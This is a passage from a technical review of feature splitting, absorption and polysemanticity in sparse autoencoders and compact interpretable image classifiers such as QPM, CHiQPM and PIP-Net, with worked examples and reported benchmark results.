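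The first-letter experiments could be adapted to images. Every spaniel is a dog, so one could look for a latent that detects dogs in general and check whether it fails to activate on images of spaniels. ImageNet already has the labels for this test.

### Are the narrower latents truer?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the extra latents in a wider dictionary. Some think a small dictionary merges distinct concepts and a larger one separates them, so the narrower latents are closer to what the model represents. Others think the extra latents mostly reflect the size of the dictionary and the loss used to train it.

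Some results suggest that small dictionaries miss real information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding the latents that had no close match in the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by about 10%. Small dictionaries also have a bias of their own. The survey reports that they merge concepts that tend to occur together, because a merged latent reduces reconstruction error when there are too few latents to represent each concept separately.

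The clearest evidence on the other side comes from artificial data with only two underlying features. Makelov and colleagues generated points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty weight they tried up to about 7. The extra latents helped to fit the scatter within each cloud, although no finer concepts existed, so a lower loss in a wider dictionary is not evidence of more concepts.

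The narrow latents don't seem to be basic building blocks either. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a dictionary for the language model GPT-2. It explained about 55% of their variance using roughly four of its own latents per direction, and the researchers interpreted these as simpler concepts that combine to make the original latents. The test covered only the directions themselves, not how GPT-2 uses them.

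A readable description of a latent doesn't show that the network treats what it detects as a separate concept. The survey cites a comparison by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries with frozen random directions or similar restrictions scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A latent that fires only on gulls facing left would be easy to describe even if the network didn't treat those gulls as a separate concept.

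I think the answer to this dispute depends on the concept. The curve detectors form a continuous loop, which is good evidence that the exact divisions are arbitrary, since dividing it into 16 latents would be as valid as dividing it into 36. There is a stronger case for treating a sub-case as its own concept if changing it alone changes the model's output. In a classifier, for example, views of wings from above could raise the scores of some species, and views from below the scores of others.

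### Remedies in dictionary training

A smaller dictionary would have fewer fragments, but also more merged concepts. Most remedies therefore keep the dictionary large and change the loss.

**Nested dictionaries.** A *Matryoshka* sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct its input several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. Jin and colleagues used groups with 1/32, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the latents, followed by the full dictionary of 65,536. The smallest group must reconstruct hooked bills by itself, so a general latent in that group has to activate on them even if a later group has a latent for hooked bills.

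Nesting the latents, as Matryoshka dictionaries do, works well against absorption in language models. In SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption for every design except Matryoshka. Jin and colleagues also found the lowest rates of splitting and absorption with Matryoshka dictionaries, but they reconstructed Gemma's activations less accurately than the alternatives. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that nesting imposes a hierarchy on the latents, so finding one afterwards doesn't show that the model uses it.

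A stricter approach would arrange latents in a tree and allow a specific latent to fire only when its general parent also fires. In the bill example, replacing the "bill" latent with the merged latent would then no longer make the representation sparser, because both would have to fire. Chanin and colleagues suggested hierarchical sparse coding, which includes rules of this kind, for future work but did not test it. Its effect on splitting in image classifiers remains to be measured.

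**Consistency penalties.** Jin and colleagues propose C²R, which adds a penalty term computed over a whole batch of inputs. For two latents with similar directions, it takes the square root of the sum of each latent's squared activations over the batch and adds the two results. If a concept appears in eight images with activation 1, the term is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ when one latent covers all eight images, but $\sqrt{4} + \sqrt{4} = 4$ when two latents cover four each. The ordinary L1 penalty is 8 in both cases, so only the new term discourages splitting.

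C²R compares each latent with the latent closest to it in direction and weights the penalty by the square of the cosine between them, so perpendicular latents have a weight of zero. The two latents for spread wings are 40 degrees apart, which gives a weight of about 0.59. The method would push them together whether they were fragments of one concept or two concepts with similar directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress legitimate distinctions of this sort.

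C²R was tested mainly on Gemma-2-2B, and also on the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. On Gemma, it had the lowest rates of splitting and absorption among the methods that preserved reconstruction quality. It also did better than OrtSAE, which penalises similar directions without comparing activations across a batch. C²R's mathematical guarantee against absorption depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs checked. These results are encouraging for language models, but they don't establish how well the penalty would work on images, where continuous variation in pose and lighting may give many latents similar directions.

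Block-sparse featurizers are the remedy with the most evidence from vision models. On artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres and other simple shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. Fel and colleagues generated these data according to their method's assumptions, so a large advantage was to be expected.

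For DINOv3, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to describe the activations to a given accuracy, including the bits needed to list which latents or blocks are active. Listing 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, listing the same 24 directions individually out of 12,288 takes about 247 bits. Each block also needs bits for several activation values, but the total was still lowest with two to four directions per block in their main comparison. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions also used only about two to four on average. This suggests that many visual concepts in DINOv3 vary internally, and that a standard sparse autoencoder would have to cover this variation with several latents.

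Whether blocks reduce absorption in image models is a separate question. In the bill example, one block could contain both $w_1$ and $w_2$ and stay active for every bill, with the position within the block showing whether the bill is hooked. But the same saving could also lead to blocks that combine unrelated concepts that often appear together, such as gulls and the sea. Blocks are also awkward for a classifier like QPM, whose head adds up one number per unit. The block's strength could serve as that number, but then a hooked bill and a straight one that activated the block equally strongly would add the same amount to the class score.

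## How does a sparse classifier head change splitting?

An ordinary classifier head can put a weight on every unit, so copies of a unit do no harm. A sparse head uses only some of the units, so a copy may take the place of a unit that would have added something new. Whether this discourages feature splitting (in this section, several units representing one concept) depends on whether the method limits the size of the weights, the number of units per class or the total number of units. None of the methods below deliberately divides polysemantic units.

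### Two identical units

Suppose two units detect white heads and have the same activation $f$ on every image. The class Western Gull needs a contribution of $2f$ from them, so their weights must add up to 2. All such pairs of weights give the same predictions and differ only in their penalty.

| Weights | L1 penalty | Squared penalty | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
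| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and −1 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same however the two units share the weight, as long as neither weight is negative. The squared penalty is lowest when each unit carries half. Only a cap on the number of units discourages using both. If the class may use five units and two of them detect the white head, only three are left for everything else.

Noise makes the L1 penalty even less effective against duplicate units. If two units for the same concept have independent errors of the same size, weights of 1 and 1 give about 30% less noise than weights of 2 and 0, which have the same L1 penalty.

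Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, built the solver that much of the later work uses, glm-saga. It fits a sparse head to the units of a finished network, using a mixture of the two penalties called the elastic net:

$$R_\alpha(w) = (1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j| .$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the penalty is 2.00 for weights of 2 and 0, and 1.99 for weights of 1 and 1. This tiny difference favours using both copies. The solver multiplies $R_\alpha$ by a strength $\lambda$ and lowers $\lambda$ step by step, producing a series of heads that ranges from one with no weights to a dense one. The user picks a head that is sparse enough and still accurate.

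On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues' sparse head used only 20 to 30 of the 2,048 units per class and reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the dense head. They also tested how much each head depended on its ten largest weights per class. With only those weights, the sparse head reached 69.8% and the dense head 58.5%. Without them, the sparse head fell to 10.8%, but the dense head only to 55.2%.

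The dense head can lose its ten most important units for every class and still classify most images correctly. Redundant units would explain this, but the remaining units could also detect different concepts that are sufficient for classification. Both heads use the same frozen units, so fitting a sparse head leaves any feature splitting in the network and only makes it appear less often in the explanation. Changing the units requires training them, either together with the sparse head or to suit it.

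### Few units per class, or few in total

A head can be sparse in two ways. It can use few units for each class, or it can use few units altogether.

Suppose ten bird species have a red eye. The model could use one red-eye unit for all ten, or ten units that each detect the red eye of a single species. In both cases each class uses one unit for the red eye, and the L1 penalty is 10 if every weight is 1, so neither a limit on units per class nor the L1 penalty favors one solution over the other. The classification loss is lower with ten separate units, because each raises the score of only its own species. A limit of 50 units in total discourages splitting, because ten separate red-eye units would use up a fifth of them.

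PIP-Net, a classifier that Meike Nauta and colleagues presented in 2023, limits the number of units per class but not the total number. Its units are "prototypes", meant to detect recurring image parts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes the network as applying a softmax across all units at each image patch, which pushes the patch to belong to a single unit. A classification layer with sparse, non-negative weights then takes the units' outputs as input. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out that older prototype networks had dense heads, in which every prototype slightly affected every class.

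The softmax in PIP-Net should make duplicate units rare, because the values at a patch add up to 1 and two duplicates could not both exceed 0.5 there. But the softmax doesn't make sub-cases rarer, because units that fire on different images never have high values at the same patch.

In their comparison on CUB-2011, Norrenbrock and colleagues found that PIP-Net used 731 units, about 12 per class. That works out at roughly three species per unit, against 20 for QPM. To measure how class-specific the units were, they defined *Class-Independence*. Let $f_{j,d}$ be the activation of unit $d$ on image $j$, and $m_d$ the unit's lowest activation on any image. For $n$ units,

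$$\tau = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \max_c \frac{\sum_{j \in c} (f_{j,d} - m_d)}{\sum_{j} (f_{j,d} - m_d)} .$$

The fraction is the share of the unit's total activation that comes from images of class $c$, and the formula uses the largest share across classes. A unit that fires for only one species scores 0%, and one that fires equally for 20 species scores 95%.

PIP-Net scored 75.6% and QPM 97.0%, so on average a single species accounted for about 24% of a PIP-Net unit's activation and 3% of a QPM unit's. On Stanford Cars, a benchmark of 196 car models, the scores were 62.9% and 96.5%. Some PIP-Net units had 99% of their activation on one class.

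The measure probably overstates QPM's result slightly. A head with 20 species per unit could not score above 95% if its units responded only to those species, so some of QPM's activation must come from images of other species. Weak background activation also counts toward the score, because the formula subtracts each unit's lowest value rather than its usual resting value. *DINO-QPM*, whose units separate more cleanly into on and off, scored 93.7%, which is still far above PIP-Net.

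PIP-Net and QPM also differ in their losses and architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the head. Two other results still make the head a plausible cause. When Norrenbrock and colleagues fitted glm-saga heads with five units per class to frozen units, Class-Independence stayed at 97.8%, close to the dense network's 98.0%. A sparse head alone doesn't make existing units class-specific, so units must become class-specific during training. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes PIP-Net's training as two steps. The first learns general units without using the classes, and only the second trains the units with the classification loss and the pressure towards few prototypes per class.

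Ordinary training can also produce class-specific units. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, and the units of the newer set have a Class-Independence of 92.6% on ImageNet. A sparse head reached 66% accuracy with only 1.1 of those units per class. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore started from the older set.

If units become class-specific, the network may learn a concept that several classes share once for each class. This is an inference from the scores, as nobody has counted how many PIP-Net units detect a red eye, and a unit with a low score might instead respond to several patterns of its species. Still, the red-eye example is a reason to expect this kind of feature splitting. It would be hard to notice, because each unit would look like a clean detector on its own images.

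### Making the units diverse

A line of models from one research group limits both the total number of units and the number used per class. The first was the SLDD-Model (sparse low-dimensional decision), introduced by Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) in *Take 5*. It uses 50 units in total and an average of five per class. They train a dense network, select 50 of its units, fit a sparse head to them with glm-saga, then retrain the rest of the network with the head fixed. The selection is greedy. The solver runs until its solution uses a new unit, adds that unit to the set, and starts again.

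With so few places, redundant units waste information, so the dense network is trained with a *feature diversity loss* that rewards units for responding to different parts of the picture. Let $m^l_{ij}$ be the value of unit $l$'s map at position $(i,j)$, $f_l$ the unit's average activation, and $w_{\hat c l}$ its weight for the predicted class $\hat c$. The loss first rescales each map,

$$\hat s^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(m^l_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(m^l_{i'j'})}\cdot\frac{f_l}{\max f}\cdot\frac{|w_{\hat c l}|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}\rVert_2},$$

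and then takes the highest value at each position:

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j} \max_l \hat s^{\,l}_{ij} .$$

The last two factors only scale the maps, so this example with two equally important units ignores them. If both units put everything on the same cell, the maximum is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so the loss is −1. If they use different cells, the loss is −2. Two white-head units that respond to the same spot would therefore give a higher loss than two that respond to different spots.

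The accuracy results fit the idea that redundancy matters mainly when few units are available. On CUB-2011, the dense ResNet-50 reached 86.6% with or without the diversity loss. With 50 units and a sparse head, the loss raised accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7% before the final retraining, and from 83.4% to 84.0% after it. On an aircraft benchmark, the gain after retraining was larger, from 88.1% to 90.1%, but the dense network also improved.

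The diversity loss, however, compares locations, not concepts. It rewards two units for detecting different patches of the same lawn. It also doesn't penalize units that detect sub-cases of a concept but never fire on the same picture, because the factor $f_l$ makes an inactive unit's map negligible. Yet it would penalize two units that detect the colour and the texture of a head, although they represent different concepts.

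Norrenbrock and colleagues also trained a version with five units per class but no limit on the total, which separates the two kinds of sparsity better than the comparison with PIP-Net does. It reached 86.5% on CUB-2011, almost the same as the dense network, and 76.7% on ImageNet, slightly more than the dense network's 76.1%. Limiting the total to 50 units reduced these figures to 84.0% and 72.8%. So five units per class were enough to roughly match the dense network's accuracy when the head could draw on all 2,048 units. Norrenbrock and colleagues didn't report how class-specific the units in the unlimited version were.

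*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), the next model in the line, simplified the weights so that each unit counts for a class, against it, or not at all. This makes the head easier to describe in words, but the number of units still varies between classes, with an average of five.

### How QPM chooses its units

QPM replaces the step-by-step selection with a single optimisation problem. It has two sets of yes-or-no variables: $s_d$ is 1 if the model keeps unit $d$, and $w_{c,d}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. The optimiser looks for the choice that maximises

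$$\sum_{c,d} a_{c,d}\,w_{c,d}\,s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{d,d'}\,s_d\,s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\,s_d .$$

In the first term, $a_{c,d}$ is the correlation between the unit's activation and membership of the class across the training images, so the term rewards assigning units to classes they predict well. The second term penalises similar units. The third favours units that respond to a small area of the image.

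The solution also has to satisfy three constraints:

$$\sum_d s_d = 50, \qquad \sum_d w_{c,d}\,s_d = 5 \ \text{ for every } c, \qquad \sum_d w_{c,d}\,w_{c',d}\,s_d < 5 \ \text{ for } c \neq c' .$$

The model keeps 50 units, every class uses exactly five, and no two classes use the same five. Requiring exactly five, rather than five on average, raised accuracy on CUB-2011 from 84.3% to 85.1%. Without this rule, classes with fewer units tended to have less general ones. That makes sense, since one or two units would have to identify a class almost by themselves.

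After solving the problem, Norrenbrock and colleagues retrain the network for 40 epochs without changing the assignment. The units can now change what they detect, but not which classes they serve. The gradient of the classification loss shows why similar units are a problem at this stage. If $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$, and $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradient for unit $j$ is

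$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_j} = \sum_{c \,:\, j \in S_c} (p_c - t_c),$$

where the sum runs over the classes that use the unit. Two units with the same list of classes therefore get exactly the same training signal from every image. They may start out different, but the classification loss gives them no reason to stay different. None of the constraints forbids this, because the third one compares classes and not units, so preventing it is left to the similarity penalty.

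### What the similarity penalty can catch

QPM calculates $r_{d,d'}$ as the cosine similarity between the two units' lists of correlations with all the classes. It sets negative similarities to zero and ignores those below a cut-off, which is chosen so that a set of 50 units with no penalty still exists. Comparing units across classes rather than individual images determines which kinds of splitting QPM can detect. The table shows invented correlations with three species.

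| Pair of units | First unit | Second unit | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White head, two copies | 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 1.00 |
| Spread wings, from above and from below | 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.99 |
| Red eye, one unit per species | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0 |
| White head and webbed feet | 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.88 |

The penalty discourages keeping duplicate units. It can also discourage keeping units for different sub-cases of a concept that never fire on the same image, as long as they fire on the same species. But it doesn't discourage keeping the red-eye units, which split a concept by class, so QPM has to rely on the limit of 50 units to prevent that kind of splitting. The penalty may well also discourage keeping both the white head and the webbed feet, which are separate concepts that occur on the same birds.

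Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the penalty by leaving out parts of the objective. To measure similarity in the finished model, they compared each unit's activations across the images with those of every other unit, took the highest cosine similarity for each unit, and averaged these values.

| Terms added to the first one | Similarity | Accuracy on CUB-2011 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 84.6% |
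| Locality only | 33.5 | 84.4% |
| Similarity penalty only | 22.7 | 85.0% |
| Both | 24.6 | 85.1% |

Adding the penalty alone reduced the similarity from 33.9 to 22.7, far more than the variation between training runs (about 1 point). The gain in accuracy, from 84.6% to 85.0%, is less certain because the standard deviations over five runs were 0.4 and 0.3 points. The test also doesn't measure the penalty's effect on sub-cases, which don't fire together and so would have a low similarity with or without it.

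A classifier head whose weights are all 0 or 1 also creates a new reason to have copies of a unit. If weights are free, a class that depends heavily on the white head can give the white-head unit a weight of 2. In QPM every weight in use is 1, and making the unit's activation larger would raise the score of every class that uses it. The only way to count the white head twice for just one class is to give that class a second white-head unit. QPM also switches off 10% of the units at random during retraining, which may favour some redundancy, by Marshall and Kirchner's argument about dropout. Both pressures are probably weak compared with the disadvantage of using up a place, but they may partly explain why some similarity remains.

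### The price in accuracy

All figures below are for ResNet-50. The CHiQPM row comes from that model's 2025 paper, discussed below, and the other rows come from the comparison in *QPM*. The SLDD-Model numbers differ slightly from those above because the images were prepared differently.

| Model | Units in total (CUB-2011) | Units per class | CUB-2011 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 76.1% |
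| glm-saga, frozen units | 809 | 5 | 78.0% | 58.0% |
| PIP-Net | 731 | 12 | 82.0% | – |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 84.5% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 50 | 5 | 85.3% | 75.3% |

QPM is 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the dense network on CUB-2011 and 1.9 points less accurate on ImageNet. Such a small loss after removing almost 98% of the units suggests that most of them were not essential. The frozen glm-saga head loses far more accuracy with the same five units per class, which suggests that letting the units adapt recovers much of that loss.

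The remaining loss could arise because the compact model lacks some concepts, or because it has all the important ones but no spare copies to average out the noise. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures. When Norrenbrock and colleagues allowed ten units per class instead of five, still with 50 in total, accuracy rose to 85.7% on CUB-2011 and 74.5% on ImageNet. So the limit per class lowers accuracy when the head has only 50 units, even though it barely lowered it in the version of the SLDD-Model with no limit on the total.

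### Similar classes, shared units

QPM forbids two classes from using the same five units, but it doesn't require similar classes to share any, so two closely related birds could use different units for the same black plumage. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint against this. It finds the pairs of classes that are most similar according to the dense network and requires most of these pairs to share four of their five units. With the usual setting, each class has one such partner on average. The Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird, for example, end up differing only in a unit for the red eye.

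This makes feature splitting by class less likely, because a concept both partners have needs only one unit. Norrenbrock and colleagues make the same point, although they didn't measure splitting directly. They also warn that applying the constraint to too many pairs makes the shared units less reliable, since some pairs don't share four general concepts.

Because of the gradient above, sharing units makes training harder. Suppose the picture shows a Bronzed Cowbird, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to that species and 0.4 to the Shiny Cowbird. A unit that both species use gets a gradient of $(0.6 - 1) + 0.4 = 0$, while the red-eye unit, which only the Bronzed Cowbird uses, gets −0.4. Only the red-eye unit learns from this picture, and it learns to fire more strongly on anything that identifies the species, not just the eye. In a small example with realistic activations, Norrenbrock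 and colleagues calculated a gradient about 4,000 times as large for the distinguishing unit as for the shared ones.

Their remedy is the *Feature Grounding Loss*, which rewards a higher average activation in the correct class's five units than in the other 45. They also apply a ReLU so that units can be exactly zero. Adding the loss reduced the share of nonzero activations on CUB-2011 from 39.9% to 22.3% without changing the accuracy, and the units matched human-labelled attributes better.

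*DINO-QPM* keeps the foundation model DINOv2 frozen and trains a small network to turn DINOv2's description of each image patch into new units, from which the usual optimisation selects 50. A concept spread over many of DINOv2's channels could therefore be gathered into one unit, although the paper doesn't test this. Accuracy on CUB-2011 was 88.3%, compared with 87.9% for an ordinary linear head on DINOv2's summary of the whole image. With 40 units and four per class, accuracy was also 88.3%.

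*DINO-QPM* also adds L1 penalties on the activations and feature maps. These suppress background noise, and raising the penalty on the maps increased accuracy considerably. Like the L1 penalty on weights, these penalties don't discourage duplicates.

### How many units affect one image?

An explanation that lists five units for the winning class leaves out the other classes. The classifier predicts Western Gull because it scores higher than 199 other classes, whose scores depend on other units. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*. Concept bottleneck models score a list of concepts, then calculate the class from those scores, so the concepts correspond to units here. They counted a concept as active for an image if its score was not zero and at least one class had a nonzero weight on it.

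By this count, which includes concepts with even a tiny effect, sparse weights hardly reduced the number of concepts in use. Label-free CBM, a model with a sparse head, used about 94% of its concepts (about 4,200) for the average ImageNet picture and 99.95% on CUB-2011. VLG-CBM, run with about five concepts per class, still used 70% on ImageNet and 99% on CUB-2011. Each class had a short list of concepts, but the lists differed between classes, and the concept scores were almost never exactly zero.

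In a model with a sparse classifier head, feature splitting can affect a decision without appearing in the explanation. The winning class may use one fragment of a concept while competing classes use others, and a reader who sees only the winning class's units cannot tell. Limiting the total number of units helps, and a QPM can never use more than 50. CHiQPM uses about 11 units per image, or 22.3% of the 50.

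Schrodi and colleagues limited the number of active concepts per image directly, by keeping only those with the highest scores and setting the rest to zero. On ImageNet this reduced the average from 3,000 to 42, and accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 79.3%. On CUB-2011 about a third of the concepts remained active. This kind of limit discourages duplicates, because they fire together and take up several of the 42 places. Sub-cases fire one at a time and take up only one place, so a concept could still be split into dozens of them.

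## Why does a compact head lead to units that detect several concepts?

Limiting the number of units discourages feature splitting, where several units represent one concept. But with fewer units, each one has to be used for more classes. A compact head, with few units in total and few per class, therefore tends to produce polysemantic units.

### Classes per unit

The size of the head determines how many classes an average unit serves:

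$$\text{classes per unit} = \frac{\text{classes} \times \text{units per class}}{\text{units}} .$$

With the usual 50 units and five per class, each unit is shared by an average of 20 species on CUB-2011 and 100 classes on ImageNet. Both are a tenth of all classes, because each class uses a tenth of the units. QPM can assign ten classes to one unit and thirty to another, but the average stays the same.

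For every unit to detect a single concept, the model would need 50 concepts that each occur in about a tenth of the classes, and every class would need exactly five of them. Real concepts aren't distributed that evenly. If only six species have a red eye, a unit that detects only red eyes can be used for just those six, and other units must then be used for more than 20 each. Alternatively, the red-eye unit can be used for 14 more species if it also detects something else.

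Few concepts fit the groups of classes that have to share a unit. There are enough combinations of units, since choosing five from fifty gives 2,118,760 different sets, far more than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet need. But a general "dog" unit, which could serve more than a hundred of those classes, wouldn't help to tell one breed from another, and each breed has only five units. Norrenbrock and colleagues add that nobody could name one concept that is equally important to 100 classes. A unit shared in this way would look polysemantic to us even if the network treated whatever it detects as one thing.

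### Joining concepts with "or"

During retraining, a unit lowers the loss by firing strongly whenever the picture belongs to one of its classes. Let $T_j$ be the set of classes that unit $j$ serves and $x$ the picture. One solution is for the unit to recognise each class separately:

$$f_j \propto \max_{c \in T_j} P(c \mid x) .$$

The unit's activation is proportional to the probability of the most likely class on its list. On CUB-2011 the unit would have to recognise about 20 species, which is most of what a classifier does.

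In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that a few shared concepts are easier to learn. Let $D_j$ be the set of concepts that the unit detects, and $K_c$ the set of concepts that go with class $c$. The second solution is

$$f_j \propto \max_{k \in D_j} P(k \mid x), \qquad \text{with } D_j \cap K_c \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every } c \in T_j .$$

Now the activation is proportional to the probability of the most likely concept on a shorter list, and every class must have at least one concept on that list. Taking the maximum works as an "or", since any one concept on the list is enough to make the unit fire.

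Suppose a classifier uses one unit to recognize ten gull species and ten sparrow species. Two concepts, a white head and a streaked brown back, might cover all 20. If a photograph shows a gull too blurred to identify, the most likely species might have a probability of only 0.3, but the probability of a white head could still be 0.95. A unit that detects the two concepts would therefore fire much more strongly than one that detects individual species.

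QPM is designed to have each unit detect a single concept. If no single concept covers all of a unit's classes, learning a second one is still much easier than learning 20 species. The more alike the classes are, the fewer concepts the unit needs.

This argument is about which solution is easier, and Norrenbrock and colleagues didn't observe how training arrives at one rather than the other. QPM's high Class-Independence doesn't distinguish the two, because a unit with 20 separate species detectors would also score 95%. They found an average of two to five concepts per unit, which is more informative because it is far below the number of classes. However, some units trained on aircraft had a concept that only one class used, which is closer to the first solution.

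### Score for the wrong classes

When a unit detects several concepts and only one of them is in the picture, it still raises the score of every class on its list. Let $T_{j,k}$ be the classes on the list that have concept $k$, and let $\mathbb{1}_T$ be a column with a 1 for each class in the set $T$ and a 0 for every other class. If only concept $k$ is present, the interference from unit $j$ is

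$$\Delta y = f_j \left(\mathbb{1}_{T_j} - \mathbb{1}_{T_{j,k}}\right) .$$

If the unit for gulls and sparrows fires at 3.0 on an image of a gull, all 20 classes gain 3.0. The ten gull classes should gain it, so the formula subtracts their gains. This leaves the 3.0 that each of the ten sparrow classes should not have gained.

This hardly raises the cross-entropy loss, because the loss depends on the exponentials of the scores. Suppose the correct class, a gull, gets 3.0 from each of its five units, for a total of 15. The table shows how much the extra 3.0 for one sparrow class raises the loss, ignoring all other classes.

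| Sparrow's score from its other units | Score with interference | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.000006 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0001 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.05 |

Each row raises the loss about 20 times as much as the one above it. Most sparrows have little else in common with a gull, so they belong in the first row, and ten of them together raise the loss by only about 0.00006. Removing interference therefore lowers the loss noticeably only where the wrong class already scores highly.

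*QPM* uses this reasoning to predict that units will be "locally monosemantic", meaning that a unit detects one concept among similar classes even if it detects others elsewhere. The paper tests this on the red-eye unit of the Bronzed Cowbird by comparing its activation on birds that people had labelled as red-eyed with its activation on other birds. When the comparison included only the Bronzed Cowbird and the very similar Shiny Cowbird, the difference was almost four times the unit's mean activation. The difference shrank as less similar species were added, because the unit responds to other patterns in those species. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal, which is fair for a single unit, but the table would lead one to expect this result.

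### Birds and cars in one model

It's hard to prove that a unit detects two concepts when all the classes are birds, since any two birds might have something in common. Norrenbrock and colleagues built CUBCars to avoid this problem. It combines the bird dataset CUB-2011 with Stanford Cars and has 396 classes and 14,138 training images. Hubert Baniecki and Przemyslaw Biecek had already used those two datasets to show that a prototype network could represent birds entirely with prototypes of cars.

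With 50 units and five per class, each unit serves about 40 classes on average. Across five training runs, units often served both birds and cars. A shared colour is unlikely to explain this, because most car models come in many colours, so colour is a poor guide to a car's class. The researchers conclude that a unit that serves both birds and cars almost certainly detects at least two concepts. This conclusion assumes that birds and cars have nothing else in common, but they might share a smooth curve or a plain background.

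The head was large enough to keep the datasets separate. With 25 units for birds and 25 for cars, each dataset would still have 53,130 possible sets of five units. But each bird unit would then have had to detect something common to 40 species. A unit used for 20 bird classes and 20 car classes can detect a narrower pattern for each group, and interference between the groups does little harm because a bird and a car seldom share many units. This may be why mixed units are efficient.

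Some of the mixing may also come from the dense network. QPM bases its assignment on that network's units, so a unit that already responded to some birds and some cars could be a good choice for both. Retraining would then strengthen both responses.

### Changing the size of the head

Norrenbrock and colleagues counted the concepts each unit detects by clustering the activations in earlier layers that accompany the unit's response. The table gives their averages for three backbones, each with the usual head of 50 units and five per class.

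| Dataset | Classes per unit | ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 19.6 | 2.38 | 2.07 | 4.05 |
| CUB-2011 | 20 | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.58 |
| CUBCars | 39.6 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.48 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 4.93 | – | – |

The number of classes per unit poorly predicts differences between datasets in how many units detect several concepts. CUBCars has twice as many classes per unit as CUB-2011, but it has almost the same number of these units with ResNet-50 and fewer with Inception-v3.

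A better test keeps the dataset the same and changes the head. Halving the total from 50 units to 25 doubles the number of classes per unit, and so does using ten units per class instead of five. Norrenbrock and colleagues varied both numbers for ResNet-50 on CUB-2011, Stanford Cars, CUBCars and an aircraft benchmark with 100 classes, averaging three training runs for each combination. Units detected more than two concepts on average in every case. This average generally rose with the number of classes per unit, at a rate that depended on the dataset.

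The trend is more convincing than the exact counts. Other rules for choosing the number of clusters gave between 2.03 and 3.74 concepts per unit on CUBCars, instead of 2.64. A cluster can also be just one variant of a concept. In one CUBCars unit, the method found three clusters, but two of them were used for exactly the same cars, so the unit may have detected one bird concept and one car concept whose appearance varied between pictures. The counts are also averages that include units the method did not split.

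The shortage of units explains why each unit detects more concepts as it has to serve more classes, but not why units averaged more than two concepts even in the least compact heads. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that some polysemanticity is always an efficient solution to the training problem. But they tried only compact heads, so we don't know whether the average would fall to one with hundreds of units.

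### Polysemanticity without superposition?

*MonoQPM* claims that QPM's head rules out superposition among the final units. The earlier paper, *QPM*, says only that the binary assignment "likely prohibits superposition".

A later layer has to combine many units, usually with some negative weights, to recover a concept in superposition. A QPM head reads five units per class and can only add them up, so training should gain little by spreading a concept over 20 units.

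But a head of zeros and ones can still distinguish some overlapping codes. In the earlier toy layer, a red crest raises units 1 and 2, a wing bar raises 1 and 3, and a headlight raises 3 and 4. If each raises its units by 1, a class that adds units 1 and 2 gets 2 for the red crest, 1 for the wing bar and 0 for the headlight, so the head can tell the three apart when only one is present. This code takes up a large share of the class's capacity, two of its five places, but it is possible, so "likely prohibits" is the better description.

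The claim also depends on how one defines superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires that the concepts' directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each concept's value to a chosen accuracy. In its example of polysemantic units that don't meet this definition, two concepts have directions at right angles, but each direction lies at 45 degrees to the axes of both units. Both units respond to both concepts, but the concepts' directions don't overlap, so rotating the coordinates gives each concept its own unit.

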